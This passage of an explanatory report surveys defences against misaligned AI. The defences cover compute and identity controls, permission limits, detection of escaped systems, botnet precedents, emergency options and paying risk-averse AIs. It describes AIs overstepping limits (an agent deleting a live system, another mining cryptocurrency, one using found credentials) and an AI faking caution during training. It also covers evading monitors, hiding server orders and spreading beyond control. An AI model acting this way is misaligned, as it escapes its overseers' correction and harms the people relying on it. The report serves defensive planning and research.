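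Others reply that there are too many sellers to control. People have already bought large numbers of chips that nobody tracks, including gaming chips, and some companies ask customers few questions. One participant in the debate had just rented 24 H100s without an identity check. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. An AI that worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups could be as hard to eradicate as a network of hackers.

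The second group accepts that governments could probably deny such an AI access to most of the world's chips, and does not claim that it could get even 5% of them. Controls on compute therefore look like the better way to keep a misaligned AI small, but they might not remove its last few copies. They also become less effective as capable models shrink. The small Qwen model in Palisade Research's demonstration needs only one chip, which is much harder to notice than 64.

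Neither control does much to stop an AI that breaks into machines instead of paying for them. Defence then depends on the machines' owners, whose security varies greatly.

### Identifying agents and limiting their permissions

A website that can recognise AI agents can set separate rules for them. Some agents already identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the internet company Cloudflare supports, an agent signs its requests with a secret key. The website uses a matching public key to check who runs the agent. If the agent misbehaves, the website can contact its operator or block every request signed with that key.

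A misaligned agent would have no reason to sign its requests, so signatures help against it only if websites turn away unsigned visitors or make them prove that they are human. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring such proof for sensitive transactions, for example through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. But AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs, and a human helper could take a stricter test on the agent's behalf.

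Investigators can also look for traces that agents leave by accident. Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing the domain names agents choose, the quirks in their language and the cloud companies they use by default, and rate this approach as moderately feasible and moderately useful.

The organisation that uses an agent can limit it more directly by giving it only the money and access its task needs. Besides setting a spending limit, the distributor could have allowed payments only to approved suppliers and kept the login details for its cloud account on a machine the purchasing agent could not reach.

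Such limits also protect against ordinary mistakes. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. Doing so caused a 13-hour outage. The agent could not have done this if its permissions had let it propose changes to the live system but not delete it.

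Limits fail when the people who set them overlook something, as researchers did with the login details that Claude Opus 5 found on its machine. Limits can also loosen over time. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful. They also lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Permissions that expire every month would slow this down, though a busy manager might renew them without checking whether they are still needed.

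### What the checks cost ordinary users

Any check strict enough to hinder a misaligned AI will also affect people who have done nothing wrong. According to Mondaq, the 2024 proposal would have had cloud companies collect personal information about prospective customers as well as current ones. Someone who only asked about renting a server might have had to hand over identity details, which hackers could later steal. Journalists and dissidents sometimes have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

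Identity checks exclude some people altogether. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many others have documents that a foreign company's software does not recognise. Delay is a smaller problem for most customers, but it can be serious in an emergency, such as when a hospital needs extra computers after a cyberattack and can't wait three days for approval.

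False alarms would be common because misaligned AIs are so rare among customers. Suppose a million customers rent servers and 10 of them are misaligned AIs. If a test flags 90% of the AIs and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 AIs and about 10,000 innocent customers. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. Cutting them all off immediately would be quicker but do a lot of harm.

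A cloud company could reduce the burden on legitimate customers by letting flagged customers keep the machines they have while it checks any request for more. It could also reserve full identity checks for large rentals, such as more than eight advanced chips at once, so that students and small businesses would rarely have to prove who they are. However, an AI running a small model might never reach that limit.

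### Finding an escaped system

Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could use *open-source intelligence*, information that anyone can legally collect, to detect an AI beyond human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and weapons monitoring, and identified 12 kinds of evidence. The table gives their ratings for six of these.

| Evidence | How feasible it is to collect | How useful it is |
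|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates or disobeys its user | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
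| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects AI conversations that users post online and has documented hundreds of incidents. This work can reveal worrying tendencies in widely used models, but an AI in hiding is unlikely to have users who post its conversations.

Excessive work is easier to see, but it may have an innocent explanation. In the cluster experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 started surplus copies, and an investigator might have taken them for an attempt to spread.

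Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run leading models the most reliable place to look. They write that monitors need no special access for this, but also that only the cloud and model companies can see the relevant records. Those companies do not currently watch for AI safety risks on behalf of outsiders, so the more practical part of the proposal is an arrangement for them to share data with independent monitors. This would not help with an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, since that agent does not need to contact the companies.

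Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open-source methods cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When they published their paper in June 2026, they also had no confirmed case to test their methods on. The cloud company's own firewall revealed that ROME, an Alibaba agent, was mining cryptocurrency, which suggests that private records will often matter more. Public evidence may be more useful for noticing trends and for persuading lawmakers to give regulators access to private records. Bollinger and colleagues want an international network to do this work, with long-term funding from outside the AI industry.

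### How botnets come back

A *botnet* is a group of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Police and technology companies have shut down many of them, and these shutdowns are the closest precedent for removing an AI that runs on other people's machines.

The botnet Emotet spread through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police forces from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet and made the infected computers contact police servers instead. The police used this connection to send them an update that removed Emotet on a preset date in April.

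Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a shutdown attempt in October 2020, when Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 main servers they had found. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. The remaining servers and operators were enough for TrickBot to recover. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, a security research group, had counted about 130,000 computers in the revived Emotet network. That was about 8% of the earlier figure, although the two counts used different methods and periods.

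The takedown was still worthwhile, since it stopped Emotet for almost ten months and kept it much smaller for some time afterwards. Defenders might do as well against a misaligned AI, but the problem would differ in two ways. Emotet's computers were controlled from central servers, which the police could seize, while AI instances that can each make their own decisions do not need central servers. On the other hand, Emotet could run on almost any office computer, but a capable AI needs a powerful chip and room for its weights, so defenders would have far fewer places to search.

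### Emergency plans and last resorts

No single company could remove an AI that had spread across many countries. Generous and colleagues describe rogue AI as a blind spot for defence planners, who assume that every adversary is a country or a group of people. The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called on federal agencies to add AI to their playbooks for cyber incidents. These playbooks would help an agency whose own AI system had failed, but dealing with an AI that was spreading abroad would also require agreements with other governments.

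RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to respond to a cyberattack causing damage worldwide. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were still spreading. RAND concludes that governments would need to establish who was behind such an attack before they could shape an international response. Until then, a country might blame a rival and retaliate.

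In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone in the worst case, where an AI has spread worldwide and threatens people everywhere. All the options could themselves cause serious damage.

| Option | Intended effect | Why it might fail | Damage it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses disable the electronics and power supply the AI depends on | Buildings shield equipment, and the AI may have protected machines or backups | Long loss of power, communications and computing; nuclear retaliation |
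| Internet shutdown | The AI's copies can no longer spread or coordinate | The internet has too many routes, and existing copies keep running | Disruption of banking, public safety, traffic control, industry and the armed forces |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI may learn to remove them | People lose the same computing power, perhaps permanently |
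| "Hunter/killer AI" | Another AI finds the rogue one and deletes it | Strict human control may make it too weak to win | It could escape control too |

The nuclear option would take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres might be similarly protected. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The pulses could also destroy the computers and power supplies that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

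An internet shutdown would be less destructive but very hard to complete. One version would disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 main servers. If these shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but the world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points and 600 undersea cables, in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping it. People would then have to find and remove the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

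Vermeer thinks the two AI-based options are more likely to work, although both are highly speculative. The makers of a hunter/killer AI could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to fight for every machine. But it might need nearly as much independence as its target, in which case its makers would be releasing a second AI that they could not fully control.

Vermeer concludes from this that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and measures that would need lengthy negotiation with other countries. These could do much less damage than the tools it examines. But officials would have to know which data centres to shut down, and governments would have to agree before the crisis on who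 could give the order.

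## Should AI systems be allowed to own resources?

Spending limits, identity checks and takedowns aim to keep a misaligned AI from holding resources. But an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose if it tries to escape and fails. Some researchers therefore propose letting AIs lawfully hold limited resources. People could then see what an AI owned and take it away if the AI misbehaved.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

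*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it openly starts making them, people will modify it or shut it down, so its only chance of achieving its goal is to take over. A wage it could spend on paperclips would give it a safer way to get some of what it wants.

How large the wage must be depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose a rebellion has a 10% chance of gaining the AI $1,000,000 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its developer offers it a certain $20,000 to cooperate. If the AI's *utility* (a number for how much it values an outcome) rises in proportion to its money, it compares

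rebel: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

cooperate: 20,000

and rebels. If its utility is the square root of its money, it compares

rebel: 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100

cooperate: √20,000 ≈ 141

and takes the payment. It would accept anything above $10,000, whereas the first AI would hold out for more than $100,000. An AI like the second one is *risk-averse*. Each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before, so a huge prize does not make up for a small chance of winning it.

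The square root works less well when the prize is the whole world. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want a quarter of everything, which no company could offer. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a curve that levels off:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because getting richer does not make the AI more willing to take risks. With α at 0.01, the first $100 raises utility from 0 to 0.63, and $500 raises it to 0.99. Utility can never exceed 1, so any wealth beyond $500 adds less than 0.01.

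A rebellion that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth about *p*. If the AI thinks people will keep their promise with probability *q*, it will cooperate for any payment above

−100 × ln(1 − *p*/*q*) dollars

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
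| 95% | 90% | None |

Thornley and MacAskill use the third case as their main example. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. They estimate that this wage is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for the same amount of AI work.

Developers would not have to get α exactly right. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be worthwhile for a very capable AI. But if α were as high as 0.1, the AI would be so risk-averse that it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

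The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that no payment will satisfy an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. The method is therefore meant for AIs that are not yet that powerful. Developers could pay these AIs to admit that their goals differ from the intended ones. How an AI spent the money would also be evidence of what it wanted.

### Can training produce this attitude?

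Developers could describe a risk-averse AI in the documents they use for alignment training. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest offering models small gambles for real money, rewarding choices that fit the curve, and letting the models spend their winnings under supervision. A program can calculate the right choice in a gamble, whereas people often struggle to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction correctly. This approach could work even if the AI's other goals were wrong, as long as it was cautious about resources.

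Developers can offer a model $100 in training but not a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the cooperative option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, and two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. At 70%, about 300 of every 1,000 instances would still make the wrong choice, and the gambles in the test were imaginary.

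Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then trained four models to behave as if they could read it. On the standard questions, two Gemma models nearly matched versions that could read the description, but two Qwen models improved much less.

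But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained on the standard questions did so only 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted.

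All four models became more inclined to choose quick rewards over larger, later ones. This might make them less interested in long-term plans to gain resources, but it would also make deferred payments less attractive to them. Deferred payment is useful for work such as alignment research, whose quality may take years to judge. If payment had to wait five years, the $394 offer would have to rise to $633 for an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year, and to almost $3,000 for one that discounts it by 50%.

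Ordinary alignment training may already help. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse, but warned that it can also discourage worthwhile risks. Thornley and MacAskill think the right pay scheme could solve this problem, much as investment funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money.

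A misaligned AI could also fake caution. If it had large ambitions and understood that it was in training, it might accept modest payments during training and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill hope that models would learn risk aversion before they could fake it, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. They acknowledge that this is speculative. GPT-4o is also an old model, and today's models may understand their situation long before risk-aversion training begins.

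Real caution can be dangerous when combined with some goals. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it carried a tiny risk of disaster. In an extreme case, it might try to wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers not to combine such caution with an unlimited goal of maximising welfare.

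### Property rights and the A-corp

A wage gives an AI something to lose only if the AI can expect to keep it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Without these rights, they argue, people and misaligned AIs each have reason to disempower the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Secure property makes continued trade more attractive. Suppose an attack would gain an AI $20 million, while honest work would earn it $3 million a year. The work is worth nothing to the AI if its developer can take back the earnings, but if a court protects them, the AI gains more from seven years of work than from the attack.

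*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which people would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners' names would be public. The argument does not depend on AIs being conscious, since ordinary companies are not conscious and can own property.

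The distributor of hospital supplies could set up an A-corp with $200,000 and give its purchasing agent the master key, a secret code that authorises the A-corp's actions. The agent could then let one instance compare prices without buying anything, and let another spend up to $5,000. A warehouse owner would check the second instance's digital permit before signing a lease. Every action would leave a signed record traceable to the A-corp and its owner, so investigators would not have to work out whether two instances were the same agent.

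If the A-corp broke a contract or harmed someone, a court could seize its assets. The AIs that run it need money for compute, so they would have reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. They would also have reason to supervise their helpers, because the A-corp would pay for the helpers' mistakes. Arbel and colleagues compare the alternative to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees committed murder, even though the employee is usually the one who can most easily prevent the crime.

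The threat of seizure works only if the AI would rather keep what it has than gamble. An AI that valued every dollar equally would risk $1 million in its A-corp for a 10% chance of $100 million. An AI with the risk attitude that Thornley and MacAskill use as an example would refuse any gain, however large, that carried more than about a 0.005% chance of a $1,000 fine. A-corps would therefore be much safer if training had already made the AIs risk-averse.

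Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would also make escape less attractive, because a copy outside the system would be "effectively unbanked". This assumes that sellers would refuse to deal with the copy, but some that accept cryptocurrency might be willing to. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they suggest that governments could require A-corps as a condition of access to American markets and compute.

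### Could lawful wealth become the danger?

At ten cents a day each, a million instances would receive $36.5 million a year. That would pay for 14,600 new instances at $2,500 each, the price in the earlier growth example. Thornley and MacAskill also recommend paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge an AI's attitude and partly because AIs might deserve fair pay. At a thousand times the minimum, the million instances would receive $36.5 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic now spends on computing. If they shared a goal and pooled their pay, the safety payments would give them the kind of holding that defenders fear.

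Thornley and MacAskill reply that people would vet what the AIs bought and shut down any that spent their money suspiciously. Risk-averse AIs would also avoid risky investments, which would make it hard for them to grow rich. They compare the wage to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine makes them less inclined to stage a coup without making them much more able to. This reply is good for AIs that already run companies or advise governments, but weaker for an AI with little access to anything, because money would greatly widen what it could do.

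The problem is more serious with A-corps because a successful one would keep growing. Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, which would leave those best at gaining and keeping resources. People would still own them, but might come to depend on them, as in the gradual handover Kulveit and colleagues describe. A public register would let governments cap how much each A-corp could hold. An AI could try to get around the cap by running several A-corps with different owners, though the register would at least show who those owners were.

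### Would an AI believe the promise?

A developer controls almost everything its model sees, so the model cannot easily check whether an offer of payment is real. Safety tests make this worse, because a model that has learned to expect invented situations may treat any offer as another test. Promises to pay in the distant future are even harder to believe, because AI might have transformed society by then.

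Thornley and MacAskill say the most important remedy is for companies to actually pay AIs, both during training and afterwards. Companies could also reserve a channel in which nobody ever makes a false offer, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Promising only small payments also helps, because an AI can see that keeping the promise would cost the company very little.

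The AI does not need to trust the developer much either. If it thinks a rebellion has a 10% chance of success and the promise has only a 20% chance of being kept, promising it $70 is enough. A criminal or another AI might offer more, but the example AI would still choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. This protects the developer only while the AI trusts the developer more than the other bidder.

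### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose the distributor's A-corp has $200,000 and causes $5 million of harm. Under *limited liability*, which protects the owners of most companies, the distributor would lose its $200,000 and the victims would bear the other $4.8 million. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear that legal personhood for AI would let companies escape responsibility this way.

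Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already make owners pay personally if they underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Someone who negligently built a harmful AI would also remain liable. They argue that making the owner pay would not deter anything if nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm.

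That last argument leaves out the victims, who need compensation whether or not paying them deters anyone. Lawmakers could require each A-corp to carry insurance, as many countries do for cars. Arbel and colleagues are also willing to make owners fully liable if limited liability proves too lenient.

### State laws against AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American states that by June had introduced or passed measures to rule out legal personhood for AI.

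| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed in 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed in 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled |
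| Ohio | Would also bar AI from owning property or leading a business | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Introduced for the 2026 session |
| South Carolina and Washington | Would deny personhood to AI and other nonhuman entities, using Utah's definitions | Introduced |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

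The Tennessee entry comes from the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Kentucky entry from James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). The last step listed for Oklahoma's bill in LegiList's *HB 3546* is from 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas about AI in future sessions.

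The sponsors' reasons vary. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that have appointed robots as chief executives and people who have tried to run chatbots for public office. The Oklahoma sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Responsibility for harm is a more practical concern. Signal Ohio reports that the Ohio bill would make developers legally responsible for any harm their AI systems cause.

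A law that only denies personhood to AI might still allow A-corps, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. The Ohio bill would be a greater obstacle because it would prohibit AI from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires company directors to be human. A charitable trust run by people could probably still pay for things an AI asked for, since the AI would not own the money.

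None of these laws stops an AI from gathering money in a cryptocurrency wallet, as Truth Terminal did, or a court from freezing some of it. But legal ownership could give the AI a reason to keep its money where a court can find it.

The Regulatory Review essay objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review it as the science changes. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which the ban would lapse unless legislators renewed it. This would keep people responsible for today's AI systems while researchers find out whether risk aversion can be trained reliably enough to make paying AIs worthwhile.

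## Should defence aim at creation or at accumulation?

Defenders who pay AIs to cooperate, limit their spending or remove their copies accept that some misaligned systems will exist. They could instead put the same effort into preventing such systems from being created. A simple calculation shows how each approach affects the overall risk.

### The chance that at least one succeeds

Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, and each has a 1% chance of gaining enough resources to cause a catastrophe. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. So there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In general,

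risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

where *N* is the number of misaligned systems and *q* is each one's chance of success. Defence at creation lowers *N*, and defence at accumulation lowers *q*.

| Misaligned systems | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Halving *N* has almost the same effect as halving *q*, because the risk depends mainly on *N* × *q*, the expected number of successes. To bring the risk below 10%, defenders have to cut that product from 1 to about 0.1. They could cut the number of misaligned systems to a tenth, make each one a tenth as likely to succeed, or combine smaller reductions in both.

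Small improvements help much less when there are many systems. If there were 10,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of success, about 100 would succeed. Halving *q* would prevent about 50 of those successes, but at least one would still be almost certain. Defenders would have to cut *q* a thousandfold to bring the chance of any success below 10%. This is a serious problem if many people can retrain a capable open-weight model, because no single developer then controls how many misaligned systems there are.

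Nobody knows the real value of either number. It's also unclear what to count, because a thousand instances of one model might behave as a thousand systems or as one. The calculation also leaves out systems that could cause a catastrophe with the access they already have, so lowering *q* to zero would not eliminate the risk.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use a similar calculation for dangers of all kinds, from asteroids to engineered diseases. They describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from happening, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a danger causes extinction is

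*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* is the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, *p* is 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three layers' failure rates halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which layer's failure rate they can halve the most times with the money they have. Reducing one rate from 2% to 1% lowers *p* as much as reducing another from 40% to 20%, although the second change looks far bigger.

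Since the easiest improvements usually come first, a large budget reduces risk more if planners divide it between *N* and *q*. Suppose the first halving of either number costs $1 billion, and each further halving of the same number costs twice as much as the one before. Halving one number four times would cost $15 billion. Halving each number twice would cost $6 billion and reduce the risk by the same amount, from 63% to 6%. With only $1 billion, planners would have to choose one.

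The exception is a layer that is almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. The same would be true of defence at accumulation if an AI became so capable that no limit on its resources could hold.

Resilience is probably the weakest of the three layers against a misaligned AI. One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples is an AI that wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its goals. They point out that a deliberate attacker, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate survivors' plans. A shelter also would not restore human control if the AI took over without killing everyone. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the first two layers, which roughly correspond to defence at creation and at accumulation.

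How a danger grows affects where a response should concentrate. Some dangers *cascade*, growing through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Others grow through *leverage*, where one or two steps multiply the damage enormously. Defenders have many chances to interrupt a cascade and few to interrupt leverage, but blocking even one step of leverage can be very effective.

A misaligned AI could grow gradually or all at once. One that starts with a single rented instance and doubles its population every 48 days needs about 16 months to reach 1,000 instances, so a cloud company that misses it in the first month has another 15 months to notice it. An AI that diverts 1,000 of its developer's chips could gain that much compute at once. This is a good reason to put the strictest controls on developers' own machines, even though outside cloud companies have many more customers to check.

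Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend detecting a cascade early, responding quickly, and making sure the danger cannot disable the response. They give the example of plans for a power cut that are stored on computers, where the power cut itself could make them inaccessible. Similarly, officials dealing with an AI that might be on their network should have the data centres' phone numbers on paper.

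### When both defences fail together

The calculations so far assume that each system and each defence fails independently of the others, which is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sudden gain in AI ability that gives each of the 100 systems a 9.1% chance of success. Without that gain, each has a 0.1% chance. The average chance per system is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to 19%, because the successes tend to happen together.

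That lower figure is only partly reassuring, because about nine systems will succeed if the gain in ability happens. Halving the ordinary 0.1% chance would only reduce the overall risk from 19% to 14%. Better everyday controls alone could not bring it below 10%, so defenders would also need measures that still work after the gain.

The two defences can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing its developer's tests and a 10% chance of getting past limits on its resources. If these are independent, it has a 1% chance of doing both. But if there is a 5% chance that a new ability defeats both defences at once, and failures are otherwise independent, the chance of getting past both rises to 5.3%, even if each defence still has a 10% chance of failing overall.

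The ability to tell when people are watching could help a model evade both defences. It could behave well in every test, then hide its server orders among the company's ordinary ones. METR found that agents were still weak at tasks requiring stealth, which is encouraging, but a sudden improvement in stealth would weaken both defences.

Defences are less likely to fail together if one of them works without detecting deception. An account with $500 in it cannot pay a $5,000 bill, no matter how well the AI hides its intentions. The AI might still persuade a manager to add money, so how well the limit works depends on the rules for changing it.

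A single cause can weaken several defences at once, even if it doesn't involve AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a regional war could weaken defences against many dangers by making countries less willing to cooperate. In such a war, governments might rush new AI models into use and stop sharing information about escaped ones.

### What each defence requires

The two defences need different people to cooperate, and their failures have different costs.

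| | Defence at creation | Defence at accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must cooperate** | A few leading developers at first, and more as others catch up | Cloud companies, banks, websites and police in many countries |
| **How visible failure is** | A misaligned model may pass every test | Attempts often leave bills, logs and complaints, but a skilled AI may hide them |
| **Cost to bystanders** | Low for training and testing; high for a worldwide ban | Identity checks, delays and false alarms |
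| **Benefits forgone** | Whatever the withheld models could have done | Some of the speed and independence that make agents useful |
| **Reversibility** | A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall published weights | A company can quickly restore a customer's access, but some emergency measures do lasting damage |
| **As AI improves** | Models may recognise tests more easily, but AI can help find better training methods | AIs may need fewer resources and hide them better, but defenders can use better AI too |

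Preventing the release of a dangerous model requires more complete cooperation than limiting compute does. Suppose 20 developers can build such a model, and each has a 95% chance of keeping a promise not to release one. The chance that all 20 keep it is only 36%, and one release could be enough to make the model impossible to recall. Limits on compute can still help when some companies don't cooperate. If companies with 80% of the world's rentable chips check their customers carefully, a misaligned AI that can't pass those checks has to compete for the other 20%. It might survive there, but it would pay more and grow more slowly.

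In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about people who misuse AI. They call restricting access to dangerous models *nonproliferation*, by analogy with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls are partly enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and warn that a cheaper way to train models could make the restrictions completely ineffective.

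Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target. For example, governments could pay for security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Some of these measures would also keep a misaligned AI from gaining resources, since a well-defended server is harder to steal. But this approach requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for being good at this.

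The case against relying on nonproliferation is weaker for misalignment than for misuse. A criminal can wait a few months for an open-weight model, but a misaligned model may be most dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone else has one like it. Training and testing at that company would protect people during that period. However, developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect many companies' models at once.

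The drawbacks of each defence depend on how strict it is. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government needs stronger justification for an action that responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual process of making laws. A worldwide halt to building more capable AI would do at least the first two. Checking every cloud customer's identity would also restrict many innocent people, so defence at accumulation may need stronger justification too.

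The history of encryption shows how hard it is to estimate the benefits lost by restricting a technology. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became essential for online banking and shopping. A halt to AI development might likewise prevent uses that nobody has thought of yet. But a government can usually lift a restriction that proves mistaken, whereas it may be unable to get rid of a misaligned AI that it has allowed to spread.

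**Visibility** is a reason to defend at accumulation, but a weaker one than it first appears. The attempts defenders catch are probably the clumsiest. If they catch 95 of 100 attempts, they learn a lot about those 95 systems and little about the five that could do the most damage. A rise in the number caught could mean that more systems are trying or that defenders are getting better at finding them.

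### How each defence changes the other

Stopping a system from taking resources can reveal a problem that its developer missed. After Alibaba's firewall caught ROME mining cryptocurrency, for example, the team changed the agent's training. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face likewise produced records of how agents behave in very large groups, a situation their developer had not intended to test.

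If the developer only trains the model not to repeat what it was caught doing, the underlying problem may remain, as it did after Claude Sonnet 4.5's narrow training. An incident is more useful if the developer also looks for its cause and tests the corrected model in situations unlike the original one.

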